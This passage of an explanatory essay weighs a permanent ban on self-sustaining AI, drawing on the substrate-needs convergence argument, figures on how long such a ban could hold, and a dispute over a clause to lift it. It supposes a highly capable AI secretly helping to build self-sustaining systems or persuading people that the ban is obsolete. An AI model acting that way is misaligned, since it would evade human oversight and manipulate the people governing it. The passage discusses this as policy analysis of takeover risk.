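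Landry, Ellen and Petillo don't expect that work to succeed. If substrate-needs convergence is true, no design can keep self-sustaining machines safe for good. Research then couldn't reduce the later risk, so any temporary halt would leave that risk unchanged, and only a permanent ban would keep people safe.

That ban would itself be a barrier that has to hold indefinitely. If it had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If people caught and stopped nine out of ten violations before anyone finished a dangerous machine, the chance of lasting a century would rise to 90%, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be negligible. For the ban to last permanently, the yearly chance of failure would have to keep falling, but cheaper computers and better robots would raise it.

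The theory is about self-sustaining machines, which need their own mines, refineries and chip factories. Inspectors can see a mine from space, but not a training run. A ban on only these machines, leaving AI that depends on people legal, might therefore be easier to enforce and to accept. However, an AI much smarter than people could help somebody build the rest of a self-sustaining system in secret, or persuade people that the ban was out of date, so the ban would probably have to cover very capable AI as well.

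Both camps could support the same law for the first few decades, but they would disagree about the clause that ends it. Aguirre needs a way to lift the limit once there is a guarantee. Landry sees any such clause as a flaw, because a mistaken guarantee would lift the limit just as a sound one would. The camps mainly disagree about the claim that no machine can control itself well enough, and a long halt would at least give researchers time to prove or refute it.

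If the claim were true, people would have to keep the ban through wars, revolutions and changes of language and religion. They could ask an AI to enforce it, but by their own theory they couldn't trust one that could sustain itself. People also have only a short record of keeping promises. The oldest alliance still in force, between England and Portugal, dates from 1373, and it lapsed for 60 years while Spanish kings ruled Portugal.
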